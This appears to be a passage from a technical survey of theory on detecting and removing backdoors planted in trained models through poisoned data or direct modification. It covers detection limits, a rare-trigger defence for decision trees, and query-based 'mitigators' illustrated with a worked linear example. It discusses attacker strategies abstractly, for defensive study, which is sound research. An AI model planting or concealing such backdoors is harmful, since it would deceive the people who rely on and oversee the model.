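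Pichler and colleagues prove a more general limit on detectors that examine a trained network and any number of clean examples to decide whether someone poisoned the training data. No such detector can handle every combination of data and attack unless the training set is enormous. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

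To see why, suppose the clean pictures are pure random noise and the attacker draws the poisoned ones from a secret list of one in every thousand possible pictures. The list is so long that the same picture would almost never appear twice, so the poisoned pictures look like any other noise. Real photographs and triggers are not like this. The theorem rules out a universal detector, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

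### Assuming that a trigger is rare

An assumption about how rare a trigger is can sometimes take the place of data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a game in which the attacker may change a function in any way, not just through training data. The attacker first chooses an original function f. A trigger x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker produces a function f* that gives a different answer at x* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

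The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the original function might contain a special rule for x* and the "backdoored" one might lack it. Suppose every allowed function outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for the rest. The attacker could start with the function that outputs 1 at x*, then move the 1 to a random input. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see a single 1 at a random input and could do no better than guess. As with the yellow square, the defender would need to know the function's history to tell whether it was the original.

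When the trigger is chosen at random after f is fixed, the defender can sometimes succeed without any examples. Christiano and colleagues prove this for decision trees, which test one bit of the input at a time until they reach an answer. The defence counts the tests made on an input and flags the input if there are too many.

Suppose a decision tree has 1,000 end points and its inputs are random strings of bits. An input reaches a particular end point 20 tests deep with a probability of about one in a million, so at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 or more tests. Suppose also that f* differs from f on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If f tests a bits of the trigger and f* tests b, the two disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least one in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger was chosen at random after f was fixed, a is almost certainly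 below 20, which means b is above 20 and the defence flags the trigger.

The defence uses the structure of the function, much as CLP uses the weights. It depends on knowing that the inputs are random bits. It filters inputs but does not repair the tree. The game does not cover an attacker who can choose the trigger, as in BadNets.

### Why an undetectable backdoor may still be removable

Cryptographic work has shown that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect. This doesn't by itself rule out removal, because a repair can treat every network the same way without determining which ones are backdoored. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such a repair to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Training a new network on clean data is an extreme example, since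 it removes any backdoor in the old one without anyone looking for it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot make the trigger rule hard to learn for a defender with equally good examples. The attacker's training program must learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples could run the same program. But these examples have to show which inputs contain the trigger, and an owner without data has none. Kaneko notes that the result applies only to reconstructing the trigger, and that a defender might remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger.

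### What removal without detection guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues call a repair procedure a mitigator. It can query the suspect function f on any input and see the output, but it doesn't examine the weights. It may also draw correctly labelled examples from the task. A global mitigator returns a complete new function, while a local one returns a corrected output for a single input x*.

The definition of security compares the mitigator's output with an ideal distribution of clean functions. This distribution may depend on the task but not on f. For every f whose error is at most ε₀, a secure mitigator must satisfy

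distance( output, ideal ) ≈ 0 and error( output ) ≤ ε₁

except with negligible probability. Many functions are accurate enough to meet the condition on f, and a backdoor attacker picks a harmful one among them. The first requirement makes that choice almost irrelevant, because the mitigator's output is practically the same whichever one the attacker picked.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such mitigators exist for three kinds of task. In all three, the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set and the true labels are close to a simple function. In the table, n is the number of values in an input, and s sets how small the chance of failure must be.

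| True labels are close to | Labelled examples | Queries to f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of n binary values | Some | Polynomial in n, s and 1/τ | A complete clean function |
| A linear function of n numbers | None | Proportional to s | One corrected output, with error up to 20n times larger |
| A polynomial of degree d | None | Proportional to d × s | One corrected output, with error larger by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |

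A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, where each weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The mitigator queries f to find which products have nonzero weights. These weights are large enough to detect in any accurate f, so the attacker has almost no influence over which products the mitigator finds. The mitigator then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples rather than from f. For some functions in this class, including shallow decision trees, this method is more efficient than the best known way of learning from random examples alone.

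### Correcting a linear function at one point

In the linear case, the defender needs no labelled examples. Suppose the true function is h(x) = 2x + 1 for inputs between 0 and 10. The suspect function f agrees with h almost everywhere, but the attacker has set f(4) to 100 instead of 9.

The mitigator finds the correct value at 4 without using f(4) or checking whether it is wrong. It queries f at two random points, say 6 and 9, and gets 13 and 19. The line through these points rises by 2 for each step to the right, so extending it back to 4 gives the correct value, 13 − 2 × 2 = 9.

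The attacker may also have corrupted one of the random points. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, a pair includes a wrong value at most 2% of the time. The mitigator therefore repeats the calculation with new pairs and takes the median. With 15 pairs, the median can be wrong only if at least eight pairs include a wrong value, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion.

To recover the function's value at 4, the defender must query points spread over the whole range. If the points were all near 4, the attacker could corrupt all of them without noticeably lowering the function's average accuracy. Averaging predictions over slightly altered copies of an image has this weakness, since the copies may all still contain the trigger.

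When the input has many dimensions, the mitigator picks two points on a random line through x*. It chooses their distances from x* so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the whole set. Nearly all of the set's volume lies far from x*, so both points end up near the far end of the line and very close together. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, they are typically about 0.04% of the line's length apart. Extending this short segment back to x* magnifies any error in the outputs by a factor of thousands.

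### The distance from image networks

These theorems do not apply to any of the image classifiers tested in data-free repair. A picture's class is not a linear function of its pixels, and approximating it with a polynomial would probably require a high degree. Even with degree 2 and 3,072 inputs, the factor (nd²)ᵈ is about 150 million. The linear and polynomial theorems also concern numerical outputs, not a choice among classes.

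The mitigator also relies on knowing that the task's inputs are uniformly distributed, which lets it generate its own random points. For images, uniformly random pixels are noise, and a network's accuracy on photographs of road signs does not predict its outputs on noise. An owner without data cannot draw random photographs from the task or check that the network is accurate enough for the guarantee to hold.

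Removing backdoors without detecting them requires an assumption about the task instead of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator that only queries the function cannot avoid such an assumption. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the answer at one input gives no information about the answer at another, and queries are no more useful than random labelled examples. In the linear example, 100 can be identified as an error because the truth is assumed to be a straight line. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and leave open whether common real-world data has any structure that could be used in the same way, and whether access to the weights would help.
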